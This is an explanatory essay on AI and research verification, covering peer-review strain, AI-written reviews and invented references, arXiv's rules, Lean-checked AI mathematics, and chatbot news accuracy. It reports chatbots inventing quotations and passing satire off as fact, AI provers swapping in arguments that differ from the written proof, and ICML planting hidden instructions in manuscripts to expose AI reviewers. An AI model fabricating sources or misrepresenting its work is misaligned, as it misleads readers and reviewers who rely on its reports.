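In 1991 the physicist Paul Ginsparg founded arXiv, a free online server for preprints, which are research papers posted publicly before peer review. Volunteer specialists check that submissions meet basic standards but do not referee them. In physics, mathematics and computer science, many researchers read new work on arXiv long before a journal accepts it.

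Journals were already struggling to find referees before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The economist Peter Achim collects the figures in his paper on AI and peer review, *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026). At six ecology and evolution journals, the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015. On one large submission system, reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. But the number of invitations more than doubled in those years because editors had more papers to review, so the total number accepted did not fall.

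The number of papers has since grown faster. The publisher Elsevier received 3.5 million submissions in 2024 and more than 4.2 million in 2025. Submissions to arXiv rose by 14% in 2025 and were 26.8% higher in the first eight months of 2026 than a year earlier, as Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) report in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*.

### What a polished manuscript used to show

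Writing a complete paper in fluent academic English used to take weeks. An editor could treat such a paper as a rough sign that its authors had worked hard and knew their subject, though this test was unfair to people writing in a second language. AI can now produce one in minutes, but a specialist may still need hours to check it.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, measured the change in 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly the social sciences and law). They had an AI model rewrite abstracts from before 2023 to identify its typical vocabulary, then looked for that vocabulary in later abstracts. They counted an author as an AI user from the first paper whose abstract showed it.

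These users went on to post 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN than similar authors who showed no sign of using AI. The largest gains went to people who probably did not grow up speaking English. Output rose by 43% on arXiv and 89% on the other two servers for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with between 24% and 46% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries.

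These figures may overstate AI's effect. An author had to submit a paper to be identified as an AI user, so the recorded start of AI use may often have coincided with a productive period. People who planned to write more may also have been quicker to adopt AI. Authors who thoroughly rewrote the AI's text would have escaped detection and counted as non-users.

Kusumegi and colleagues also examined whether complex writing still indicated good research. They scored each abstract by the length of its sentences and words, and recorded whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but with a lower chance among papers that had them. The same reversal appeared in the referees' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a leading AI conference in 2024.

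Editors can therefore learn less from good prose than they used to. But the study measured quality by what referees accepted, so the reversal also suggests that complex prose was not enough to persuade referees. They may have found the research weak, or just recognized the style and disliked it.

### How many reviews AI writes

Referees also use AI. Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, and one of the largest, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), makes its reviews public. In November 2025 Bradley Emi of Pangram Labs, which sells AI-detection software, reported in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* that AI had written 15,899 of the roughly 75,800 reviews for the 2026 conference. More than half of all reviews showed some AI involvement. ICLR let reviewers use AI for spelling and grammar, but having it write a whole review could break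 the conference's code of ethics.

Pangram's program, EditLens, sorts texts into five categories, from fully human to fully AI-generated. To test it, Emi ran it on the ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT. It labeled none of them fully AI-generated. Of the more than 10,000 reviews, it labeled only 12 as edited by AI to any degree, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025).

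Old reviews are an easy test for a detector because nobody had polished them with AI. Saha, Juneja and colleagues made a harder test in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) by having AI models improve the grammar and flow of human reviews. Pangram's detector caught 98.3% of fully AI-written reviews and flagged no untouched human ones, but wrongly labeled 3.1% of the polished reviews as AI-written. This error is too small to explain the 21%, because even if AI had polished every ICLR review it didn't write, these rates would put the true share of fully AI-written reviews at about 19%.

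A larger uncertainty is about reviews that AI wrote up from a person's main points. *Sem-Detect* (2026) describes another detector and compares it with EditLens on reviews of about 600 papers from the same conference.

| Detector | Fully AI-written | Refined by AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditLens | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| Sem-Detect | 5% | 61% | 34% |

Nobody knows how these reviews were actually written, so the comparison cannot show which detector is more accurate. Both detectors indicate that AI was used in most of them. Their results differ on how often AI replaced the reviewer's own judgment, which matters more. Emi argues that it often did, because reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores, and polishing the wording should not change a score. But lenient or hurried reviewers may be more likely to use AI, which would produce the same pattern.

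In 2026 another AI conference, ICML, used hidden instructions rather than writing style to detect AI use in reviews. The instructions, placed in the manuscripts, told any AI reading them to leave a secret mark in its review. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organizers found that about 1% of all reviews broke a no-AI rule the reviewers had accepted, and rejected 497 papers in response. The 1% is not comparable with Pangram's 21%, because ICML allowed some reviewers to use AI, and reviewers who pasted only part of a paper into an AI might have left out the hidden text.

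### Invented references in the literature

The best-measured damage so far is to reference lists. AI models sometimes make up references, and authors copy them without checking. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched several databases for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references can't be matched because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the study counted only failures above the rate from before ChatGPT. The table gives its estimates for August 2025. PubMed Central, unlike the other three, contains peer-reviewed journal articles.

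| Source | Invented share of references | Number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued to December, the total for 2025 would be about 147,000. AI is very probably the main cause. The rate was stable until late 2022 and later rose most in the fields and papers with the strongest signs of AI writing. Most of the affected papers contained only a few invented references, so a small group of fraudsters cannot account for the problem.

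Moderators and referees let most invented references through. An estimated 79% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, whose job does not include checking reference lists. Zhao and colleagues also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints into journals and found that 85% of the preprints' invented references remained after peer review. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found that the number of papers with such references published at computational linguistics conferences rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025, about 2.6% of the total.

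An invented reference does limited harm by itself. It wastes the time of anyone who looks for the source and gives credit for work that nobody did, usually to researchers who are already prominent. It also shows that the authors did not check their text, but their findings may still be correct. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether AI had made published findings less reliable. They think real references that do not support the claims they are cited for are more common than invented ones, but there is not yet a reliable way to count them. They also fear that future AI models will learn the invented references from the published papers they are trained on.

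### arXiv's new rules

On October 31, 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* that its computer science section would take survey articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Survey articles summarize existing research, and position papers argue for an opinion. arXiv was receiving hundreds of surveys a month and, 404 Media reported, complained that many were "little more than annotated bibliographies." arXiv described the change as stricter enforcement of existing rules, which had never guaranteed that it would take such papers.

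arXiv published no data to support the decision, so Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, gathered some. Using Pangram's detector, they found that AI had written 43% of computer science surveys and position papers in 2025, compared with 23% of other papers. But other papers are so much more numerous that they included almost six times as many AI-written ones. The rule also affects some fields much more than others. Surveys and position papers make up about half of the section on computers and society, but only 2% of the section on computer vision.

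The rule makes more sense as a way to save moderators' time than as a way to keep out AI-written papers, since it misses most of those and blocks many that people wrote. The work of judging surveys now goes to the referees of journals and conferences, who were already short of time. SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, faced the same pressure and turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025 to relieve its moderators, according to its director, Cohen (2026).

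In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced that arXiv will ban authors for a year if their paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what AI wrote for them. Afterward they may post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted. Dietterich's examples of such evidence included invented references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an offer to make further changes to a summary. Authors may still use AI as long as they take responsibility for the result.

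Some researchers thought a one-year ban was too harsh for a first offense. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, raised a practical objection in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). Thousands of arXiv papers a year probably contain invented references, and staff would have to judge each case and hear appeals, which would take up the time the ban was meant to save. If they pursued only a few cases, authors would have little reason to fear the ban. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin welcomed it as a measure against paper mills, businesses that sell fake research papers to people who need publications.

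The ban has turned out to be more flexible than the announcement suggested. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year. Only some will first have to submit peer-reviewed work, and that restriction typically ends after three such papers. All co-authors who agreed to be listed share the blame, but arXiv would not suspend a collaboration of thousands because of one member.

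The ban relies on evidence that is easy to remove. An author who deletes the chatbot's remarks and looks up every reference can still submit a worthless paper. But the ban does make authors do some checking, which takes them much less time than it would take a moderator.

Richardson also pointed out that arXiv's stated mission is to share research quickly and freely, not to judge it. Both new rules send authors to peer review for that judgment, so arXiv now relies more on the older gatekeeper that its users had partly bypassed.

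### How cheaper papers could reduce verified knowledge

The greater fear is that researchers will establish less even as they write more. Achim offers a mathematical argument for how this could happen. Unlike the earlier example of a journal swamped by bad submissions, this model keeps the number of researchers fixed and assumes the editor always uses the best possible rule.

The model has researchers, an editor and reviewers. Each researcher knows how good their own work is, but the editor can see only a paper's scope, meaning how ambitious and extensive it is. Before anyone submits, the editor announces how deeply reviewers will examine papers of each scope. The aim is to get as much verified knowledge as possible from the reviewers' limited time, where verified knowledge means the expected scientific value that review establishes.

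Scope helps the editor because a large paper is costly to produce. The editor can design one combination of scope and review for strong researchers and another for weak ones. A weak researcher will choose the intended option only if

value of the strong option − value of the weak option ≤ extra cost of the larger paper,

where both values are what the weak researcher would get. Suppose the strong option would be worth 10 to this researcher and the weak option is worth 6. If the larger paper costs 5 more to produce, imitating a strong researcher does not pay. If AI cuts the extra cost to 1, it does.

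The editor can then demand still larger papers from strong researchers, but reviewers have to read them. The editor can also have strong work reviewed less deeply and weak work more deeply until the gain from imitation falls to 1, or treat everyone alike. Each of these responses moves reviewers' time away from the work where it would establish the most.

Achim proves that once technology passes some threshold, further progress cannot increase the knowledge that reviewers can verify in a fixed amount of time. An editor's best rule for a given level of technology would also have worked at a slightly earlier level, because papers were harder to produce then and weak researchers had less reason to imitate strong ones. Reviewers would have verified the same amount in the same time, so the earlier editor could do at least as well as the later one. Below the threshold this reasoning can fail, because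 easier writing also makes some research worth doing at all and makes strong researchers more willing to take on ambitious projects.

The reviewers' response can make the loss worse. They are volunteers, and in the model they give more time when an average hour of reviewing establishes more. They stop when

cost of one more hour = *φ* × *V*/*T*,

where *V* is verified knowledge, *T* is total reviewer time and *φ* is how much reviewers care about their contribution. When *V* falls, they offer less time, and *V* falls further. Suppose the cost of an extra hour rises in proportion to the time already given, and 1% more reviewer time would verify 0.5% more knowledge. A small initial loss then grows by a third, so that a 3% loss becomes about 4%.

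The decline in verified knowledge stops if the editor ends up treating all researchers alike, because AI then has no distinction between them left to erode. Society may also be better off even if less is verified, because research costs less to produce.

### Which assumptions drive the result

The decline depends on the editor being unable to see the quality of each researcher's work. If the editor could see it, easier writing would never reduce verified knowledge in the model and could increase it. Real editors are somewhere in between, since they know authors' records and can reject obviously poor work in a few minutes. But Kusumegi and colleagues warn that relying on authors' records could cancel out the gains AI has brought to researchers outside the famous universities.

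The model also assumes that AI makes papers easier to produce without improving the research in them. The proof therefore does not cover an AI that also improves the research, for example by catching a weak researcher's statistical mistakes before submission.

The model's most important assumption is that AI does not make reviewing easier. Achim states this, and also shows that better checking tools would increase both verified knowledge and the time reviewers are willing to give. He does not work out which effect would be larger if AI improved both writing and reviewing. He also does not estimate where the threshold lies, so journals cannot use the model to tell whether they have reached it.

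### How well AI reviews papers

Trials suggest that AI is already useful for part of peer review. In 2026 the AI conference AAAI supplied an AI review alongside the human ones. Baumann and colleagues report that participants in a large survey preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors and raising points that nobody had considered. Participants also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. At ICLR in 2025, an AI commented on human reviewers' drafts, and 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their text.

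AI has been less reliable at judging which papers are good. Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and a Claude model review 60 papers from ICLR 2026. GPT-5.1 gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude gave 6.1, while the human reviewers gave 4.3. The AI scores correlated only weakly with the human scores (0.15, where 1 is a perfect correlation) but more strongly with each other (0.49). AI reviews of the same paper were also more alike than human reviews were, so a second AI review added less than a second human one. GPT-5.1 used the phrase "if not, can you comment on" for 13% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the human reviews appeared in fewer than 1%.

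The team then compared human and AI scores on 8,015 papers that had received both kinds of review at the conference. Human scores ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one 82% of the time, and AI scores did so 71% of the time. These rates measure agreement with the conference's decisions, which may themselves have been wrong. Decision-makers may have given less weight to reviews that looked AI-written, and human reviewers often disagree about which papers to accept.

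Another of the team's experiments bears directly on Achim's model. They gave an AI each paper and its AI review, and had it rewrite the text without doing new research. The AI reviewers scored the rewritten papers 0.45 points higher. An editor who relied on such scores would again be rewarding polish, which now takes almost no effort to produce. Newer models than GPT-5.1 may be harder to fool, but authors can also use them to rewrite their papers.

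Most of the 14 conference organizers and senior reviewers whom Chakravorti and colleagues interviewed wanted to limit AI to supporting tasks and leave judgments of novelty and importance to people. That would save time only on tasks that people don't have to redo. For example, a program can look up every reference in a paper, and nobody has to repeat the search. But the economist Alex Imas, whom Emi cites, argues that judging the quality of an AI's review takes as much effort as reviewing the paper. Mathematicians can avoid this problem by writing proofs in a suitable formal language, which lets a computer check every step.

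## AI-written mathematics and computer-checked proof

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's stack of oranges. After years of work, the twelve referees told the *Annals of Mathematics* that they were 99% certain the proof was right but could not check all the computer calculations behind it. Hales then led a project to rewrite the whole proof so that a computer could check every step, and finished in 2014. Mathematicians therefore had a way to check proofs that referees could not fully check, several years before AI began to produce such proofs in bulk.

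### What Lean checks

Lean is one of the main languages for writing computer-checkable proofs, known as formal proofs. Leonardo de Moura started it at Microsoft Research in 2013. The nonprofit Lean FRO has supported it since 2023.

An ordinary paper leaves out steps that the author expects a specialist to fill in. In Lean, every step has to follow from a rule of logic, a definition or a theorem that Lean has already checked. To prove that two even numbers have an even sum, for example, an author can write them as 2*m* and 2*n*, and Lean confirms that 2*m* + 2*n* equals 2(*m* + *n*). A small program called the kernel does the checking, and the result doesn't depend on how polished the writing is or who the author is.

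The kernel confirms only that the proof establishes the statement in the code. A person still has to check that this statement means the same as the theorem in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives an example. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Somebody might translate this as "for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*." That statement is false in Lean, where zero is a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

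The translated statement is therefore false, and Lean would accept a very short proof of its negation. That proof would be correct, but anyone who mistook the translated statement for Fermat's theorem would think that a computer had refuted the theorem.

A mathematician who knows Lean would notice this mistake at once. Other statements are much harder to check, because Lean's main library, Mathlib, does not yet define all the concepts they use. Stating one version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines of extra code. The company Axiom has a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional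 groups on the list. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

Running the check can be difficult too. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and the company had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores. The kernel can also contain bugs, and in August 2026 Lean's developers published an account of one serious enough to undermine the guarantee that whatever Lean accepts is true.

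### The 722 manuscripts of October 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts that solve or make progress on 372 problems, all written by a model it had not released. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

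OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. None of the three had Lean code. A complete formal version would have exposed the error, because Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty step.

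About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, but the code does not always cover the main result. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, or 13%, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered every main result, and some of it was apparently unfinished.

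No single organization is responsible for checking the rest. Where a paper has code, somebody who knows Lean has to compare the formal statement with the written one and then run the code. In mid-November, Buzzard wrote that nobody had done this systematically, though he had no reason to expect failures. *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* (Cole, 2026) reports that a project called HumanLean has begun to flag mismatches between AI-written papers and their formal proofs, and that a test of nine papers found no errors. This result is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

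Roughly 400 papers had no code at all. Either specialists must read the arguments in these papers or OpenAI must produce formal versions. The company has promised to add more formal versions as it obtains them, and warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, quotes this warning and sorts 188 of the papers by subject. It also marks which groups of results have Lean code, so specialists can find the ones that most need a human reader.

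Even when the formal statement is right, the written proof may be wrong. An AI translating a paper into Lean code succeeds when the kernel accepts the result, so it may replace a faulty argument with a different one. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, did not correspond to the written proof. Despite such a mismatch, the theorem is still proved if the formal statement is correct. But someone who studies the paper to learn why the theorem is true may be studying an argument that no computer has checked.

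Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. Their result concerns the hardest possible cases, so it does not show that an AI would usually mistranslate an ordinary paper.

### The proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists

In 1954 the physicists Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills proposed a kind of theory that later became the basis for describing the forces inside the atomic nucleus. Physicists have calculated with the quantum version for decades, and experiments support their predictions. But nobody had proved that a mathematical object with all the properties they assumed exists. Proving this is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. The other half is to show that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero.

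OpenAI announced a proof of the first half in late October 2026 and gave the material to a committee of five outside experts. David Gross, a Nobel laureate in physics, chaired the committee. Another member, Arthur Jaffe, had helped write the official description of the prize problem.

The committee accepted that the proof was correct. But Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the hard question for such a problem is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced," since a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid. The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

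The problem resembled the misstated version of Fermat's theorem but was much harder to spot. Finding it took people who knew what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory and could say which further properties would rule out anything else.

The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction builds on. Checking the proof in Lean could not have revealed this, because a formal proof shows which theorems an argument uses but not who first had the idea.

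Mathematicians objected that they could not see the proof. *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) reports that the written version ran to 1,147 pages and that the committee was still holding both it and the Lean code in early November. Douglas and colleagues defended a short delay because it let them publish the proof with an account of what it did and did not establish. They compared this to arXiv's practice of holding papers for a few days while moderators look at them.

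However, they conceded that the group applying such a policy should not also set it. On November 25 they released all the remaining OpenAI material they had, marked as unassessed, along with the problems they already knew about. They want a professional society to lead a discussion of what the rule should be.

### Credit, importance and explanation

Credit had been disputed before. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with a Lean proof for every result. Experts soon accused the company of research misconduct over its mathematical work (Scientific American, *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was meeting the usual standards for mathematicians. It also promised small updates to the paper. Taking responsibility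 for correctness did not answer the complaint, because a correct proof can still fail to acknowledge the people whose ideas it uses.

An AI can search for earlier papers, but somebody has to judge how much of a new proof was already in them. In the First Proof Project's *Third Batch* (2026), about 30 expert referees graded five AI systems on ten unpublished research problems, with separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution.

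Lean also doesn't measure a theorem's importance. It accepts a correct proof that 2 + 2 = 4 just as it accepts a correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Even a famous problem's importance depends on who is judging it. The Yang–Mills result probably matters more to mathematicians than to experimental physicists, who already had predictions they could test. Mathematicians also value a proof for methods they can use elsewhere, which they can learn only by understanding the proof.

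Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton think that the lack of human understanding undermines the whole enterprise. In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticizing and using it, not by inspecting a chain of formal steps. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton apply that argument to the October release, which they call "industrial pollution." They write that because human attention is limited, a flood of unread papers makes the valuable ones harder to find.

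Their argument is persuasive about attention but weaker about truth. If experts have confirmed that a formal statement is right and the kernel has accepted the proof, other mathematicians can safely rely on the theorem before anyone has understood the proof. The papers without code are a heavier burden, because specialists must spend time on them just to find out whether they are correct.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, takes a position between these two in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. Mathematicians also trust an authority when they cite a theorem from a refereed journal without reading the proof, and refereeing is less reliable than Lean's verification.

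### How mathematicians and journals have responded

In September 2026, nine prominent mathematicians and physicists formed the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). OpenAI had approached some of them about creating an advisory board, but they set up an unpaid, independent group instead. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) traces the idea to OpenAI's response to a protest statement by mathematicians.

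The group asked mathematicians how AI companies should release their results and received more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models. If they continue, it wants them to

- cite earlier papers that contain the same ideas, even if the model found those ideas independently;
- formalize proofs as far as possible and state clearly what remains unchecked;
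- publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time and the cost for each result, and say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve;
- pay for the work of understanding the results, without directing it.

OpenAI followed some of this advice a week later. It published figures on the problems it had attempted and promised to fund workshops, but released only ten summaries of the model's reasoning for the whole collection. AGMAI had also asked for a repository that no AI company controls. OpenAI used its own and said it was still exploring alternatives.

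Under these recommendations, journals would keep their usual role for papers that a responsible mathematician fully understands. Papers that nobody understands would go to a public repository, so referees would not have to work out proofs that the submitters could not explain. The recommendations are advice to AI companies and do not bind journals.

Thirty-two mathematicians met at a Harvard summit in October. The resulting report, Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), recommends that the profession stop giving most of the credit to whoever first proves a result, especially when an AI could have produced the proof with little work. It says departments should also reward people who turn a verified AI proof into something readable. It suggests that job applicants might leave future plans out of their research statements for now, presumably because an AI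 could finish the work first. It also recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice and that authors remain responsible for their claims, whatever checks a computer has run. The summit left journal publishing for a possible later meeting.

*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), a paper by specialists in formal proof, supports a large effort to translate existing mathematics into Lean but warns that a rushed one would probably do lasting damage. Unreviewed definitions, like those behind Axiom's theorem, could cause such damage. If a library contains a wrong definition, Lean's kernel will still accept later proofs that build on it, but those proofs may not mean what their authors intended.

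### Why few other fields have an equivalent

Software comes closest to mathematics here, because engineers can write a formal description of what a program should do and prove that the program does it. Lean FRO notes that Microsoft has used Lean this way to verify cryptographic code in everyday use. The method has the same weakness as in mathematics, because a program can match a description that leaves out something important.

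Most fields cannot copy this because their papers, unlike a formal proof, do not contain everything a reader needs to check them. A report of a drug trial depends on whether the patients existed, took the drug and recovered. A computer can rerun the statistics, but it cannot establish these facts from the text. In other fields, the claims are hard to state precisely enough for a computer to check. Historians who disagree about whether newspapers caused a war, for example, also disagree about what counts as causing one.

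Crystallography, the study of how atoms are arranged in solids, has had automated checks for decades. Its journals run submitted structures through software that looks for impossible distances between atoms and other inconsistencies. Yet in 2010 one of these journals announced that two groups of researchers had faked at least 70 published structures. They made many of the fakes by taking genuine measurements from other crystals and changing one or more atoms in the structure. The fakes had passed the checks in use when they were submitted, and the journal discovered them while developing better checks.

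## Chatbots in place of editors and doctors

Readers and patients have mostly relied on editors and doctors because no computer can check a news article or a diagnosis the way Lean checks a proof. Chatbots now answer their questions directly. When somebody asks about a strike, a chatbot typically searches the web, takes passages from several pages and writes a new text with links to some of them. The chatbot still depends on the work of editors, who may have checked every sentence on those pages, but nobody has checked the new text.

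The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people in its international survey get news from chatbots each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% call chatbots their main source. Among chatbot users, 44% trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of everyone else.

### The broadcasters' audit of news answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest tests of these answers. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions from real audiences to the free versions of four chatbots. They asked in 14 languages and told the chatbots to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the chatbot had added opinions of its own. The table gives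 the main results from the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025).

| Chatbot | Answers with any significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

The four chatbots were about equally accurate, making significant errors in 18% to 22% of answers. In late May, five weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT named him as the current pope. Perplexity gave three quotations about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham. Two appear to be made up, and the third changed a union leader's words. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a satirical Radio France sketch as fact.

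In the Radio France case, the chatbot used a broadcaster's name to support a claim that the broadcaster had never certified. A survey described by Reeves (2026) in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* found that people trust AI answers only as much as the news brands those answers cite. In a BBC survey, 42% of British adults said they would trust a news outlet less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

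The 45% of answers with a significant problem include any that gave no sources, even if everything in them was true. The journalists worked for organizations that compete with chatbots for audiences, and they did not put human-written articles through the same test. The rate also varied by question. Leaving sourcing aside, 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

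The BBC had run a smaller test six months earlier. Between the two tests, the share of answers in the BBC's sample with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. The first test used paid versions of some chatbots and the second used free ones, so the technology may have improved more than this. The share with accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance in samples of 362 and 237 answers.

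The EBU (2025) wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 results, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Those results describe models that are now well out of date.

Newer tests by other groups have had mixed results. In the summer of 2026, the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. For example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that the chatbots challenged such falsehoods more often than the search engines did. But that August, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found several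 models repeating false claims about wars and faked images, sometimes after Full Fact had published a correction.

Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* says that many answers were reliable and that no model repeated the central falsehoods on the more sensitive civic questions. The common faults were giving out-of-date figures and presenting rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Chatbots can also get each fact right and still mislead by leaving out context, as the audits described in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) all found. An editor who knows the subject would normally catch this kind of mistake, but readers are unlikely to.

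### Lost visits to publishers and Wikipedia

Readers could protect themselves by following the links, but most do not. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary above its results, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when it showed none. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of those visits.

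People say they click more often than this. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the source, which would be nearly half of the chatbot users. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a separate survey of ChatGPT users that put the share who click at one in four. Part of the gap may arise because chatbots and search summaries are different products, but people probably also overstate how often they check.

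Pew's comparison does not prove that the summaries reduced clicking, since Google may show them for questions that need no further reading. Mehrzad Khosravi and Hema Yoganarasimhan found better evidence in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026). They compared English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese, when Google's summaries had reached only the English ones. Visits to the English articles fell by about 15% relative to the others. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that overall human page views were down by about 8% on the year before, once it had removed bots posing as people.

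News publishers seem to have lost more, about a third of their Google search traffic in a year. The Financial Times reported a fall of 25% to 30% in readers arriving through search. AI summaries may be one cause, but changes in Google's ranking formula and in people's habits could also have contributed. Publishers expect it to get worse, and only 38% of the editors and executives surveyed for Reuters Institute's *Journalism and technology trends and predictions 2026* were confident about the prospects for journalism.

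If a newspaper gets half its visits from search and loses a third of those, it loses a sixth of its total visits and roughly a sixth of the advertising revenue that depends on them, while its reporters and copy editors cost as much as before. Business Insider cut about a fifth of its staff in May 2025, partly blaming sharp falls in traffic. Publishers with strong subscription revenue lose less at first, but they find many new subscribers through search.

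Chatbots still depend on people to report on events such as council meetings, unlike the advertisers who left newspapers in Clay Shirky's account. Some AI companies therefore pay large publishers for their articles. Wikipedia does not sell advertising, but it finds its volunteers and donors among its readers, so fewer visits could eventually mean fewer people to correct its articles.

### Grokipedia's sources

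A chatbot that draws on Wikipedia is at least using text that people have argued over. In Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, an AI model called Grok writes the encyclopedia itself and chooses the sources. Readers can suggest corrections but cannot edit the articles. Musk presented it as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he considered politically biased.

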